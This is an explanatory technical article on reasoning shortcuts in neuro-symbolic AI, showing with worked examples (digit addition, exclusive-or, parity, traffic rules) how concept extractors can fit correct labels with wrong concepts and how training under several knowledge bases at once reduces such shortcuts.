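# Training one concept extractor on several knowledge bases to remove reasoning shortcuts

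## How correct labels can teach the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. One widely studied design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that maps a raw input, such as a photograph, to concepts. Concepts are discrete facts about the input, such as whether a traffic light is red. The knowledge base is a set of logical rules that turns the concepts into a label, such as "stop". People write the rules beforehand, and training changes only the extractor.

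Besides its accuracy, the design has the advantage that a person can trace a decision from the concepts through the rules to the label, and an engineer can reuse the trained extractor with different rules. Both depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. Ordinary training doesn't check this directly, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive and the data normally pair each input only with its label.

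### Adding two digits

The standard small example is digit addition. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, the label is their sum, and the knowledge base is a single rule, Y = C₁ + C₂. A training example might consist of a picture of a 3, a picture of a 5, and the number 8, with no labels for the individual digits. The hope is that, over enough pairs, a model can get the sums right only by recognizing the digits correctly.

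Training must pass an error in the sum back through the rule to the network. Logical rules are all-or-nothing, but gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, needs quantities that change smoothly. Three solutions recur in the literature. DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language with neural networks built in, adds up the extractor's probabilities for all concept combinations that give the correct label under the rules, and training pushes that total towards one. The Semantic Loss is a penalty on an ordinary network that outputs both concepts and label, and it grows as the network puts more probability on concepts that contradict the rules. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to make the rules as true as possible given the correct label.

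When a pair of digit images is labeled with its sum, 9, the digits could be any of ten ordered pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). Under DeepProbLog, the extractor scores perfectly on this example whether it puts all its probability on (4, 5) or on (3, 6). Only the other training examples can distinguish these two pairs.

### Groundings and reasoning shortcuts

Sometimes the training examples fit wrong concepts as well as the right ones. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, reduces digit addition to two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A single network that reads each image separately can learn the right digits, but it can also learn to output 4 for every 2, 1 for every 3, 3 for every 4 and 6 for every 5. The sums are then 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both labels come out right and the training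 loss is as low as possible. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of these four symbols fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

A grounding α maps each true concept to the concept that the network outputs for it. The intended grounding is the identity, which maps a 4 to a 4. A reasoning shortcut is any other grounding that still gives every training input its correct label. In general, a grounding acts on whole combinations of concepts, so the network's output for one digit might depend on the digit beside it. A shared per-symbol extractor applies the same network to each symbol separately, so its grounding acts on single symbols, as in the example above.

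The support is the set of true concept combinations that occur in the training data. In the example it has two members, (4, 5) and (3, 2). A symmetry is a one-to-one relabelling of the concepts that leaves every label unchanged. Every symmetry except the identity is a reasoning shortcut, whatever the support. Some shortcuts are not symmetries, either because they merge several concepts into one or because they would give wrong labels on combinations outside the support.

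A shortcut does not lower label accuracy, at least on data like the training data, so a developer who checks only label accuracy will not notice it.

### Counting the groundings that survive

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this observation into a count. Write g for a combination of true concepts and β for the function by which the knowledge base computes a label from concepts. In digit addition, β(4, 5) = 9. A grounding α survives training if

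β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

On the left side, the network's grounding α replaces the true concepts before the rules compute a label, while on the right side the rules compute the label directly from the true concepts. If the two labels agree for every combination of concepts in the training data, the labels cannot rule out α. According to the theorem, the number of perfect solutions equals the number of maps α that the network can express and that pass this test. The identity map always passes and is not a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is one less.

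The count rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input determines the concepts, so someone who sees the image could in principle identify the true digit, whatever the handwriting. A smudge that might be a 1 or a 7 violates this assumption. When it holds, an extractor that gives the same output for all images of the same concepts is equivalent to a map from true concepts to output concepts. Counting networks then reduces to counting these maps, and the theorem doesn't need to refer to the images. The second assumption is that the concepts determine the label. Addition satisfies it because two digits have exactly one sum, but a rule that allowed either of two actions in the same situation would not.

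The theorem also covers only extractors that commit to one answer. A real network can spread its probability over several answers, for instance by giving a picture of a 4 a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 3. For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under the two assumptions, every perfect solution is a weighted mixture of committed ones. Two surviving groundings therefore allow infinitely many mixtures, though the usual architectures cannot express all of them. If only one grounding survives, it is the only perfect solution, so counting the committed groundings is enough to tell whether the solution is unique. When the second assumption fails, this guarantee no longer holds, and there may be uncommitted solutions that the count misses.

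They also showed that the three training methods share the same committed shortcuts. All three check a definite set of concepts against the rules in the same way and differ only in how they score uncertain ones. Switching from DeepProbLog to Logic Tensor Networks may change which solution a run reaches, but it does not remove any of these shortcuts.

The number of concept maps that produce correct labels can be very large. Suppose the network can express any map and the training data contain every combination of concepts. If M combinations share a label, the network can map each of them to any of the M and still get the label right. That gives M to the power M possibilities for that label alone, and the possibilities for different labels multiply. In digit addition, the ten pairs with sum 9 contribute a factor of ten billion.

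### Exclusive-or, worked in full

Exclusive-or is small enough to check by hand. The input shows two symbols, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. One shared extractor reads both symbols. The only four maps from {0, 1} to {0, 1} are the identity, the swap (0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0), always 0, and always 1. The table lists each map's outputs for every pair and the resulting label.

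| True pair | Correct label | Identity | Swap | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0), label 0 | (1, 1), label 0 | (0, 0), label 0 | (1, 1), label 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1), label 1 | (1, 0), label 1 | (0, 0), label 0: wrong | (1, 1), label 0: wrong |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0), label 1 | (0, 1), label 1 | (0, 0), label 0: wrong | (1, 1), label 0: wrong |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1), label 0 | (0, 0), label 0 | (0, 0), label 0 | (1, 1), label 0 |

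Both constant maps fail on the two unequal pairs. The identity and the swap are correct on all four possible pairs. More images would help the network tell the shapes apart, but not determine which shape represents 0. The swap is a symmetry in the sense defined above because flipping both symbols never changes whether they are equal.

A smaller support can let more wrong maps fit the labels. If the training data held only the equal pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two middle rows of the table would disappear and all four maps would fit.

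When the label is the exclusive-or of two binary symbols, an extractor that looks at both symbols together can fit every label with the wrong concepts. It can map each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues count 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps that fit the labels, because each of the two equal pairs may go to either equal pair and each of the two unequal pairs to either unequal pair. One of the 16 is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. One shortcut outputs (0, 0) for both equal pairs and (0, 1) for both unequal pairs. An extractor that learns this map computes the exclusive-or itself and stores the answer in the second symbol, and the rule then reproduces that answer.

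### Pedestrians as red lights

Wrong concepts do no harm if people need only correct labels on familiar data, but they do harm when someone relies on the concepts themselves. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that must choose between "stop" and "go". The concepts are whether the image shows a red light, a green light and pedestrians, and the rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

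Suppose the extractor outputs "red light" whenever a red light or a pedestrian is present, and never outputs "pedestrian". The rule then correctly yields "stop" for scenes with a red light, a pedestrian, or both. With neither present, the answer is the same as with a correct extractor. Every label is right, even if the training set contains every possible combination of lights and pedestrians. An extractor that swapped the two concepts would also get every label right, because the rule treats them alike. Unlike the swap, which is a symmetry, the first shortcut merges the two concepts.

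Now an engineer reuses the extractor in an autonomous ambulance, whose rules let it ignore red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency call. The extractor outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, so the rules, applied correctly, yield "go".

The model's explanations can be wrong even if the rules stay the same. If the original car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would give a red light that is not there as the reason. Formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a model mathematically, has the same problem. A proof that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true establishes little if that concept is never true when a pedestrian is present.

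Marconato and colleagues found something similar on real footage when they trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes with 21 binary concepts and four possible actions, using only the action labels. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. When they added concept annotations, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. The theory assumes a perfect fit to the labels, and an action score of 71.4 is far from that, so some of the gap may be ordinary error. But ordinary error less easily explains why, for certain actions, the model trained only on action labels mapped every true combination of concepts to the same output.

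### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues use the counting formula to identify the four factors that determine the number of shortcuts: the knowledge base, the support, the training objective and the extractor's architecture.

Marconato and colleagues regard the knowledge base as the main cause of reasoning shortcuts. Shortcuts require rules that give the same label to different combinations of concepts, and some rules do this much more often than others. Their survey compares two rules over two binary concepts. The label 2C₁ + C₂ takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each of the four combinations, so if all four labels occur in training, no shortcut exists. With the label "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share the label 1, and a network can confuse them and still predict the label correctly. Stricter rules would reduce this ambiguity, but they may not be possible when the rules describe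 something outside the designer's control, such as traffic law. Another option is to train the same extractor under a second set of rules as well, so that a wrong assignment of concepts has to fit both sets.

The effect of the support is easiest to see in the two-example addition problem with its 59 wrong readings. Adding two examples, a pair of 5s with the sum 10 and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, removes all 59 shortcuts. The pair of 5s forces the network to read a 5 as 5. The old example with the sum 9 then determines the 4, the new one with the sum 8 determines the 3, and the remaining one determines the 2. The extra data helped only because it contained new combinations. With exclusive-or, the ambiguity remains even when the data include every combination.

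So far, the training objective has rewarded only correct labels. One alternative adds a reconstruction penalty, which requires a second network, the decoder, to redraw the input from the concepts and a separate description of the handwriting. This penalty can remove shortcuts that merge concepts. In the original two-example problem, for instance, one shortcut outputs 4 for both a 2 and a 5, 1 for a 3, and 5 for a 4. The decoder would then have to draw two different digits from the same concept, so the penalty would stay high. The penalty doesn't remove one-to-one relabellings, such as the swap in the exclusive-or task, because the decoder can learn to draw a 0 wherever the concept is 1.

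An extractor's architecture determines which maps it can learn. Marconato and colleagues tested this on data containing every combination, using digit addition and three-bit exclusive-or, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. For each training method, they trained models until 30 fit the labels almost perfectly, then counted how many of those had learned a shortcut. With unrestricted extractors, the share on three-bit exclusive-or was 100% for all three methods. On addition it was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When they restricted the extractor so that each output concept depended only on its own true concept, the share fell to 0% for every method on both tasks.

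When the same extractor reads every symbol, a complete training set rules out wrong readings in some tasks but not others. In digit addition, two images of the same digit d have the label 2d, and the extractor must read both images the same way, so it can only read them as d. In three-bit exclusive-or, reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 flips three bits, which changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even and gives the wrong label. In two-bit exclusive-or, the same swap flips only two bits and leaves the label unchanged. For example, (0,0) and (1,1) both have the label 0. A shared extractor can therefore learn the swap even from a complete training set.

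## Early 2023: concepts that fit one task and fail the next

The ambulance in the previous section was a thought experiment about an extractor that learns under one set of rules and then has to work under another. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, February 2023) turned this into a training problem in which a model must solve neuro-symbolic tasks one after another. The rules or the data can change between tasks, but the tasks share concepts whose meaning stays fixed, so the digit 3 means the same thing under every rule.

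Continual learning is the study of models that learn tasks in sequence. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that the old task relied on, and performance on the old task collapses. The usual remedies are to replay stored examples, penalize changes to important weights, or keep the new network's outputs close to the old one's.

Marconato and colleagues pointed out that these strategies don't use knowledge bases, while ordinary neuro-symbolic models forget. Combining the two reduced forgetting, but the combined models could still learn reasoning shortcuts, which hurt their performance over the sequence. This happened even when the models had detailed rules from the start and reasoned with them exactly, so neither missing rules nor approximate reasoning can explain it.

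### When a shortcut is optimal

The paper gave a formal condition under which a shortcut scores as well in training as the true concepts. DeepProbLog pushes the total probability of the concept combinations that give the correct label towards 1. A model is therefore optimal for a task if and only if, for every training input, every combination to which it gives nonzero probability agrees with the rules and the label. This condition does not require the concepts to be the true ones. If the extractor puts all its probability on one combination for each input, the condition reduces to the test for surviving groundings in the previous section.

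With several tasks, the condition must hold for each task under its own rules and on its own data. The concepts that remain good for every task seen so far are those in the overlap of the tasks' optimal sets. This overlap always contains the intended concepts, but it may or may not contain a shortcut from the first task, and the first task's training loss doesn't indicate whether it does.

### Three digits and a later task

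*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short workshop paper by Marconato, Teso and Passerini from the same year, gives a small example of what can go wrong. A network that reads each digit separately is trained on two sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. Exactly one incorrect reading also fits both sums. In it, the network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, and 2 as 1, which gives 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2.

Suppose a second task has the single example 1 + 2 = 3 (this continuation is not in the workshop paper). A network with the correct concepts already gets it right, so its loss is zero and training changes nothing. A network with the shortcut computes 0 + 1 = 1 and has to change. The new task contains no images of 0, so suppose the network still reads 0 as 1. It can then fit the new example in four ways.

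| New reading of 1 and 2 | New task: 1 + 2 = 3 | Old example: 0 + 1 = 1 | Old example: 0 + 2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 as 0, 2 as 3 | 3 | 1 | 4: wrong |
| 1 as 1, 2 as 2 | 3 | 2: wrong | 3: wrong |
| 1 as 2, 2 as 1 | 3 | 3: wrong | 2 |
| 1 as 3, 2 as 0 | 3 | 4: wrong | 1: wrong |

Every way of solving the new task makes the network fail the old one. In the second row, the network has learned to read 1 and 2 correctly but now fails both old examples, which it had got right only because its error on 0 cancelled its errors on 1 and 2. Judged by label accuracy alone, this would look like ordinary forgetting, but the cause is that the concepts were wrong from the beginning.

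A later task may not expose the shortcut. If the second task were 0 + 3 = 3, the network could keep its reading of the first three digits and learn to read 3 as 2. It would then read the sum as 1 + 2, which also equals 3. The wrong reading would fit both tasks, so perfect scores on both wouldn't show that the network had learned the right concepts. Whether a new task helps depends on how it combines the shared concepts.

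### Concept labels and rehearsal

Marconato and colleagues built three benchmarks to study these effects. MNAdd-Seq spreads digit addition over a sequence of tasks. MNAdd-Shortcut has two addition tasks, with data that allow a shortcut. CLE4EVR replaces the handwritten digits with computer-rendered scenes of objects. On each, they measured accuracy on both concepts and labels, and also tested the models on combinations unlike those in training.

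Their remedy, COOL (concept-level continual learning), combines concept supervision with concept rehearsal. For supervision, the training data include the true concepts for a few inputs. For rehearsal, the model keeps some inputs from earlier tasks together with the concept probabilities it gave them at the time, and training on new tasks penalizes it for drifting away from those probabilities.

Replaying stored concept predictions preserves more of what a model has learned than replaying stored labels. The model computes label probabilities from concept probabilities, so if its concept probabilities for a stored input stay the same, its label probabilities do too, under any knowledge base. A small change in the concept probabilities changes the probability of a label by at most the same amount. If the model replays only labels, its concepts can still change. For example, if it replays a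 pair of digits with only their sum, 9, it can switch from reading the pair as (4, 5) to reading it as (3, 6) without increasing its loss.

But rehearsal preserves whatever the model learned, right or wrong. In the three-digit example, rehearsing the shortcut would hold the network to reading 1 as 0 and 2 as 1, which contradicts 1 + 2 = 3. The model would have to give up either the new task or its stored concepts. The concept labels matter because they can rule out the shortcut. In this example, one labeled digit is enough, since once the network must read 0 as 0, the two sums fix the readings of 1 and 2.

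On the three benchmarks, COOL performed well throughout the task sequence, while other strategies failed. This supports combining labels with rehearsal, but COOL does not rely on label supervision alone. It also uses information that the other models may not have and that someone has to provide.

### In sequence or all at once

Much of the trouble in the three-digit example comes from the order of training. When the network trains on the new task alone, the loss no longer includes 0 + 1 = 1, so the constraint from the first task is lost unless replay, rehearsal or some other mechanism preserves it. If the network instead trains on all three examples together, the shortcut fails on 1 + 2 = 3, and only the correct reading fits all three sums.

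Training on all the tasks at once, which the continual-learning literature calls offline training, keeps every task's constraints in force but adds no new ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* reports that models trained offline on both tasks of MNAdd-Shortcut still often learned the shortcut, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. The simplest interpretation is that a wrong grounding can satisfy both tasks, as it does with 0 + 3 = 3 above, although a failed search for the correct solution could in principle look similar. The next section covers a theorem from later in 2023 about when joint training leaves only the shortcuts common to all the tasks.

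The paper's evidence on multiple tasks is therefore less encouraging than the ambulance example might suggest. A second task can reveal that a model has learned the wrong concepts, but the model can also solve that task using them.

### Counting shortcuts in three-bit parity

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) first released *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, the workshop paper that supplied the three-digit example, as a preprint in March 2023. They asked how many solutions a single task leaves open, an early version of the counting argument described in the previous section. They credited the discovery of reasoning shortcuts to the continual-learning paper and to independent work by Zenan Li and colleagues on learning with logical constraints.

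Their test case was three-bit parity, another name for the three-bit exclusive-or of the previous section. There are eight combinations, four with each label:

- label 0: 000, 011, 101, 110
- label 1: 001, 010, 100, 111

If the training data contain all eight and the extractor is unrestricted, there are 4⁴ = 256 possibilities for each label and 256 × 256 = 65,536 in total, of which one is correct.

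The paper then considers two ways of reducing the number of solutions. The reconstruction penalty rules out merging, so each group of four can only be shuffled. This leaves 4! × 4! = 576 solutions, a large reduction, but 575 of them are still shortcuts. Concept supervision requires each annotated combination to map to itself, which removes it from the count. The table applies the paper's formulas to three-bit parity, with the same number of annotated combinations in both groups.

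| Combinations annotated, out of 8 | Solutions with labels and annotations | Solutions with reconstruction as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Annotating half of the combinations removes more than 99% of the wrong solutions, but without reconstruction, removing the last shortcut requires annotating every combination. With reconstruction, six annotations are enough, because the one combination left in each group can then be assigned in only one way. The number of annotations required grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with each additional bit. By the same formulas, ten-bit parity would require annotating all 1,024 combinations, or 1,022 with reconstruction.

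To test whether training finds such solutions, Marconato and colleagues trained a small encoder and a small decoder. The encoder received the three bits directly rather than as images, so errors in image recognition could not explain the results. Without concept supervision, it learned shortcuts both with the label objective alone and with the reconstruction penalty added. The paper shows one example of each, which establishes that a network can fit a very simple problem perfectly and still learn the wrong concepts. It doesn't report how often this happens, and the frequency can't be inferred from the counts, since gradient descent need not reach all 65,536 solutions equally often.

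They concluded that, in general, labels alone identify the concepts only if each label is compatible with exactly one combination of concepts, which is rare in neuro-symbolic tasks. They also called the true concepts "hard, if not impossible" to recover in practice. That claim is stronger than their count supports, because the count assumes an extractor with no restrictions on what it can learn. In the three-digit example, where one network reads each digit by itself, a single annotation was enough. They expected progress from combining well-chosen annotations with restrictions on the model, especially ones that keep the concepts separate from each other.

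The March paper's formula can be used to estimate the effect of adding a second set of rules, though the paper didn't examine this remedy. The number of solutions depends on how many combinations share a label. If a second rule gave every input another label, equal to its first bit, each group of four would split into two groups of two. The number of solutions would fall from 65,536 to 256, with no concept annotations beyond the first bit, which the new label reveals.

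## Why joint training keeps only the shortcuts that all tasks share

The second label in the parity example cut the number of solutions from 65,536 to 256, according to the workshop paper's formula. In May 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved a general result about adding labels in this way (Proposition 4 of their paper). It applies to one concept extractor trained on T tasks at once by minimizing the average of their losses. The tasks have different knowledge bases, but their inputs show the same combinations of concepts.

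According to the proposition, every committed solution that minimizes the average loss is also a best solution of one larger task. The larger task's knowledge base is the conjunction of the T knowledge bases, which means that all their rules must hold together. The number of committed solutions is the number of groundings α that the network can express and that satisfy

βₜ(α(g)) = βₜ(g) for every task t and every g in the support,

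where βₜ is the function by which the knowledge base of task t computes a label. This is the single-task test, applied once for each task.

The conjunction makes sense only if each task has its own label. For a 4 and a 5, the rules Y = C₁ + C₂ and Y = C₁ × C₂ contradict each other, since Y can't be both 9 and 20. With separate labels Y₁ and Y₂, both rules can hold, and the label of the larger task is the pair (9, 20).

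### The proof

The proof assumes, as the single-task count does, that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine each task's label. The paper's proof uses a bound on the log-likelihood, but the argument can be given in four steps.

1. A task's loss on one input is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and positive otherwise.
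2. The intended grounding has zero loss on every task, because true concepts and correct rules always produce the correct label. The lowest possible average is therefore zero.
3. An average of numbers that can't be negative is zero only if each of them is zero. A good score on one task can't make up for an error on another.
4. A committed grounding has zero loss on a task exactly when it gives the correct label for every combination in the support. To reach the lowest average, it must do this on all T tasks. The survivors of joint training are therefore the intersection of the tasks' surviving sets.

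The label of the larger task is the list of all T labels, and two lists are equal only if they agree in every position. A grounding therefore solves the larger task exactly when it solves each of the T tasks.

Two consequences follow that the paper doesn't state explicitly. Adding a task with correct rules can remove shortcuts but never create one. The weights of the tasks in the average don't affect which groundings remain, as long as every weight is positive, but they may affect which of the remaining groundings a training run reaches.

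By the proposition, the two problems have the same best solutions, but their losses can differ a lot elsewhere. In the two-symbol example, let one task be exclusive-or and the other be "and" (are both symbols 1?). Suppose the network is given two 0s and puts half its probability on (1, 1) and half on (0, 1). The combination (1, 1) gives the correct exclusive-or, and (0, 1) gives the correct "and". Each task's correct label gets probability one half, so the average loss is about 0.69. But neither combination gets both labels right, so in the larger task the correct pair of labels has probability zero and the loss is infinite. Training on the conjunction may therefore follow a different path from training on the average.

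### Sixty readings under three tasks

In the two-example addition problem, a 4 and a 5 sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 sum to 5. A shared extractor can fit both sums in 60 ways. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues add a second label that records whether the first digit is greater than the second. They show that this removes shortcuts that fit the sums but not the comparisons. Shortcuts that fit both remain, such as reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, which gives 3 + 6 and 4 + 1. The survey doesn't give the number of remaining shortcuts, but it is easy to work out by hand because the two examples have no digit in common.

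| Tasks trained together | Readings of (4, 5) | Readings of (3, 2) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum and "greater than" | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, product and "greater than" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row contradicts the survey's claim that only the intended reading predicts both the sum and the product. With these two examples alone, a network can read every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4, since 5 + 4 and 5 × 4 are also 9 and 20. It can also exchange 2 and 3. Neither the sum nor the product depends on the order of the digits, so together they can't determine which image is the 4. The comparison does depend on the order, so adding it to the sum and product removes the three remaining shortcuts, although with the sum alone it leaves 15 readings.

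### What happens when a condition fails

Step 2 of the proof depends on correct rules. The paper assumes that someone supplies the rules in advance, that they are correct, and that no training example violates them, so the proposition doesn't cover models that learn their own rules. A wrong rule can exclude the intended grounding and leave only a shortcut. Suppose the labels of the second task follow "and", but an engineer has by mistake written the rule for "both symbols are 0". The intended grounding then fails, because for two 1s the label is 1 but the rule yields 0. The swap, which reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, fits perfectly, because it reads two 1s as two 0s and the rule yields 1. The swap also fits the exclusive-or task, so the only perfect solution to joint training on the two tasks gets every concept wrong, and the engineer could not detect this from the loss.

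Other mistakes leave no perfect solution. If the engineer writes "or" where the labels follow "and", the network must read both symbols in a pair of 0 and 1 as 0 to match the label 0, and then two 1s can't produce the label 1. The two losses now conflict. With DeepProbLog's loss, equal weights and all four pairs equally common, a shared extractor minimizes the total loss by reading every 0 correctly and giving each 1 only about a 60% chance of being a 1. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the loss stays well above zero however long training continues.

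A second task constrains the readings of the first only through concepts that occur in both. MNIST-EvenOdd illustrates this, although all its examples follow the rule of addition. Its training sums combine either two even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8) or two odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9, 3 + 9). Marconato and colleagues point out that the shortcuts in the two halves are independent, so their numbers multiply. If the network reads 6 as s, the even sums force it to read 0 as 6 − s, 4 as 10 − s, 8 as s + 2 and 2 as 8 − s. These are all digits only when s is between 1 and 6. That gives six readings for the even half and, by the same reasoning, six for the odd half, or 36 in total. The paper gives seven for each half and 49 in total, but its equations allow only six for each half.

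Adding one example with a digit from each half, 0 + 1 = 1, removes all 35 shortcuts. The even sums allow the digit 0 to be read as any value from 0 to 5, and the odd sums allow the digit 1 to be read as any value from 1 to 6. Within these ranges, the two readings total 1 only if both digits are read correctly, and those two readings fix all the others.

The concepts must also mean the same thing in both tasks. If "pedestrian" includes cyclists in one dataset and excludes them in the other, no single reading is correct for both, and this has the same effect as a wrong rule.

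A count of committed groundings can miss a shortcut when the concepts don't determine the label. Suppose the concept is the color of a traffic light, and the rules require "stop" at red and "go" at green but allow either at amber. DeepProbLog divides the probability equally among the allowed labels. If drivers in the data stop at half of the amber lights, an extractor that reads amber correctly predicts the labels as well as possible. An extractor that responds to every amber light with 50% red and 50% green predicts them equally well. The count misses this solution because always reading amber as red, or always as green, would predict the labels less well. If drivers stop at 70% of amber lights, the correct reading still predicts an even split, so a blend of 70% red and 30% green fits the labels better.

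The intersection argument still partly holds. If the true concepts reach the lowest possible loss on every task, the average loss is lowest only when each task's loss is lowest, even if that minimum is above zero. A second task, deciding whether the light is amber, would then rule out the blend of red and green, because that blend gives the answer "yes" no probability. But the count no longer works, because the intersection may contain uncertain solutions that no list of committed groundings includes.

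The proposition covers only networks that fit every task perfectly, and real networks come close at best. A small average loss limits the loss on each task, which cannot exceed the average times the number of tasks. But with ten tasks, an average of 0.07 could mean nine perfect tasks and one with a loss of 0.7, which is about as good as guessing on a yes-or-no question. That task may be the one that would have removed the shortcut, so developers need to check the loss on each task separately. According to the survey, bounds from statistical learning theory apply to imperfect networks, but nobody has yet combined them with the counting approach.

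### Tasks with different training data

Proposition 4 assumes that every task has the same support. In practice, one dataset may contain scenes that another lacks. The paper doesn't treat this case, but the proof carries over with one change. If Sₜ is the support of task t, a grounding survives when

βₜ(α(g)) = βₜ(g) for every task t and every g in Sₜ.

A task constrains how a combination is read only if the task's data contain that combination. When all the tasks use the same rule, the formula reduces to the single-task count on the pooled data. This was the case in the three-digit example, where 1 + 2 = 3 added a new combination but used the same rule, addition.

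When the tasks have different rules, shortcuts can remain even if the pooled data are complete. Suppose the exclusive-or task contains all four pairs of symbols, but the "and" task contains only (0, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping 0 and 1 turns each of these two pairs into the other, and their "and" is 0 either way, so the "and" task doesn't remove the swap. Adding a single pair of equal symbols to the "and" task would remove it. For example, (1, 1) would become (0, 0), which changes the "and" from 1 to 0.

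An extractor that reads both symbols together needs more than that. To count its possible maps, take each combination of symbols, count the outputs that give the correct label in every task containing that combination, and multiply these counts. Exclusive-or alone leaves the 16 maps counted earlier. If the "and" task contains only the pair (1, 1), that pair can be read only one way and 8 maps remain. If the "and" task contains all four pairs, the reading of (0, 0) is fixed as well and 4 maps remain. A combination that occurs in no task's data can be mapped to any combination, so its factor is the total number of combinations. The survey counts such cases as shortcuts too, even if the network reads every training input correctly, because they concern how it would read inputs absent from training.

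### When a second task removes nothing

A second task is useless if its label can be computed from the label of the first. Suppose there is a function h with β₂(c) = h(β₁(c)) for every combination of concepts c, and suppose the second task brings no new combinations. Then any grounding that survives the first task satisfies

β₂(α(g)) = h(β₁(α(g))) = h(β₁(g)) = β₂(g),

and so it survives the second. This criterion is not in the paper, though it follows directly from the formula.

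With two symbols, the label "equal" is 1 minus the exclusive-or, so adding it removes no further shortcuts. Adding "and" removes the swap. In each cell of the table, the correct label comes first and the label under the swap second.

| True pair | Pair under the swap | Exclusive-or | Equal | And |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1: wrong |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
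| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0: wrong |

The function h has to work for every combination the network might output, not just those in the training data. Suppose the data contain only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1). The exclusive-or labels are 1 and 0, and the "and" labels are 0 and 1, so the second label is always the opposite of the first. Training on the "and" task still removes the swap, which reads (1, 1) as (0, 0). That misreading leaves the exclusive-or label at 0 but changes the "and" label from 1 to 0.

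With an unrestricted extractor and complete data, the second task removes at least one shortcut exactly when β₂ can't be computed from β₁. In that case, two concept combinations g and g′ have the same first label but different second labels, so a map that sends g to g′ and changes nothing else survives the first task and fails the second. An extractor shared across symbols can't always express such a map, so the second task may remove no shortcuts even when β₂ can't be computed from β₁. For example, with three symbols per input, one task could be to tell whether the first two differ and the other whether the last two differ. Neither label determines the other, but a map that swaps two symbol values wherever they appear survives both tasks.

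The same reasoning sets a minimum number of tasks when the extractor is unrestricted. To leave no shortcut, the tasks must together give each combination of concepts its own list of labels. With k binary concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations, so if every task is yes-or-no, at least k tasks are needed. If the 21 concepts of the driving dataset BDD-OIA could vary freely, at least 21 such tasks would be needed, about as many as asking for each concept directly. Restrictions on the extractor therefore matter a great deal when a designer wants to use fewer tasks.

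### The symmetries that tasks have in common

When the support is complete, the symmetries of a task form a mathematical group. The identity is a symmetry, and if two relabelings each leave every label unchanged, so does applying one after the other or undoing either one. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) bases its account of reasoning shortcuts on this group.

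Completeness matters because the second relabeling acts on the output of the first, which may lie outside the training data. Suppose the exclusive-or data contain only (0, 0), and a network's map sends (0, 0) to (1, 1), (1, 1) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) to (0, 0). The map gives the correct label on the training data, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have label 0. But applying it twice sends (0, 0) to (0, 1), which has label 1.

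By Proposition 4, the symmetry group under joint training is the intersection of the individual tasks' symmetry groups, which is also a group. For an extractor that reads both symbols together, exclusive-or has 2! × 2! = 4 symmetries, because a symmetry can only permute pairs that share a label. "And" has 1! × 3! = 6. The two groups share only the identity and the swap of (0, 1) with (1, 0). That swap remains a symmetry after adding any number of tasks that ignore the order of the symbols, such as sums and products. Other pairs of tasks share only the identity, even though each task has other symmetries. Certain pairs of modular sums, which give the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, are an example.

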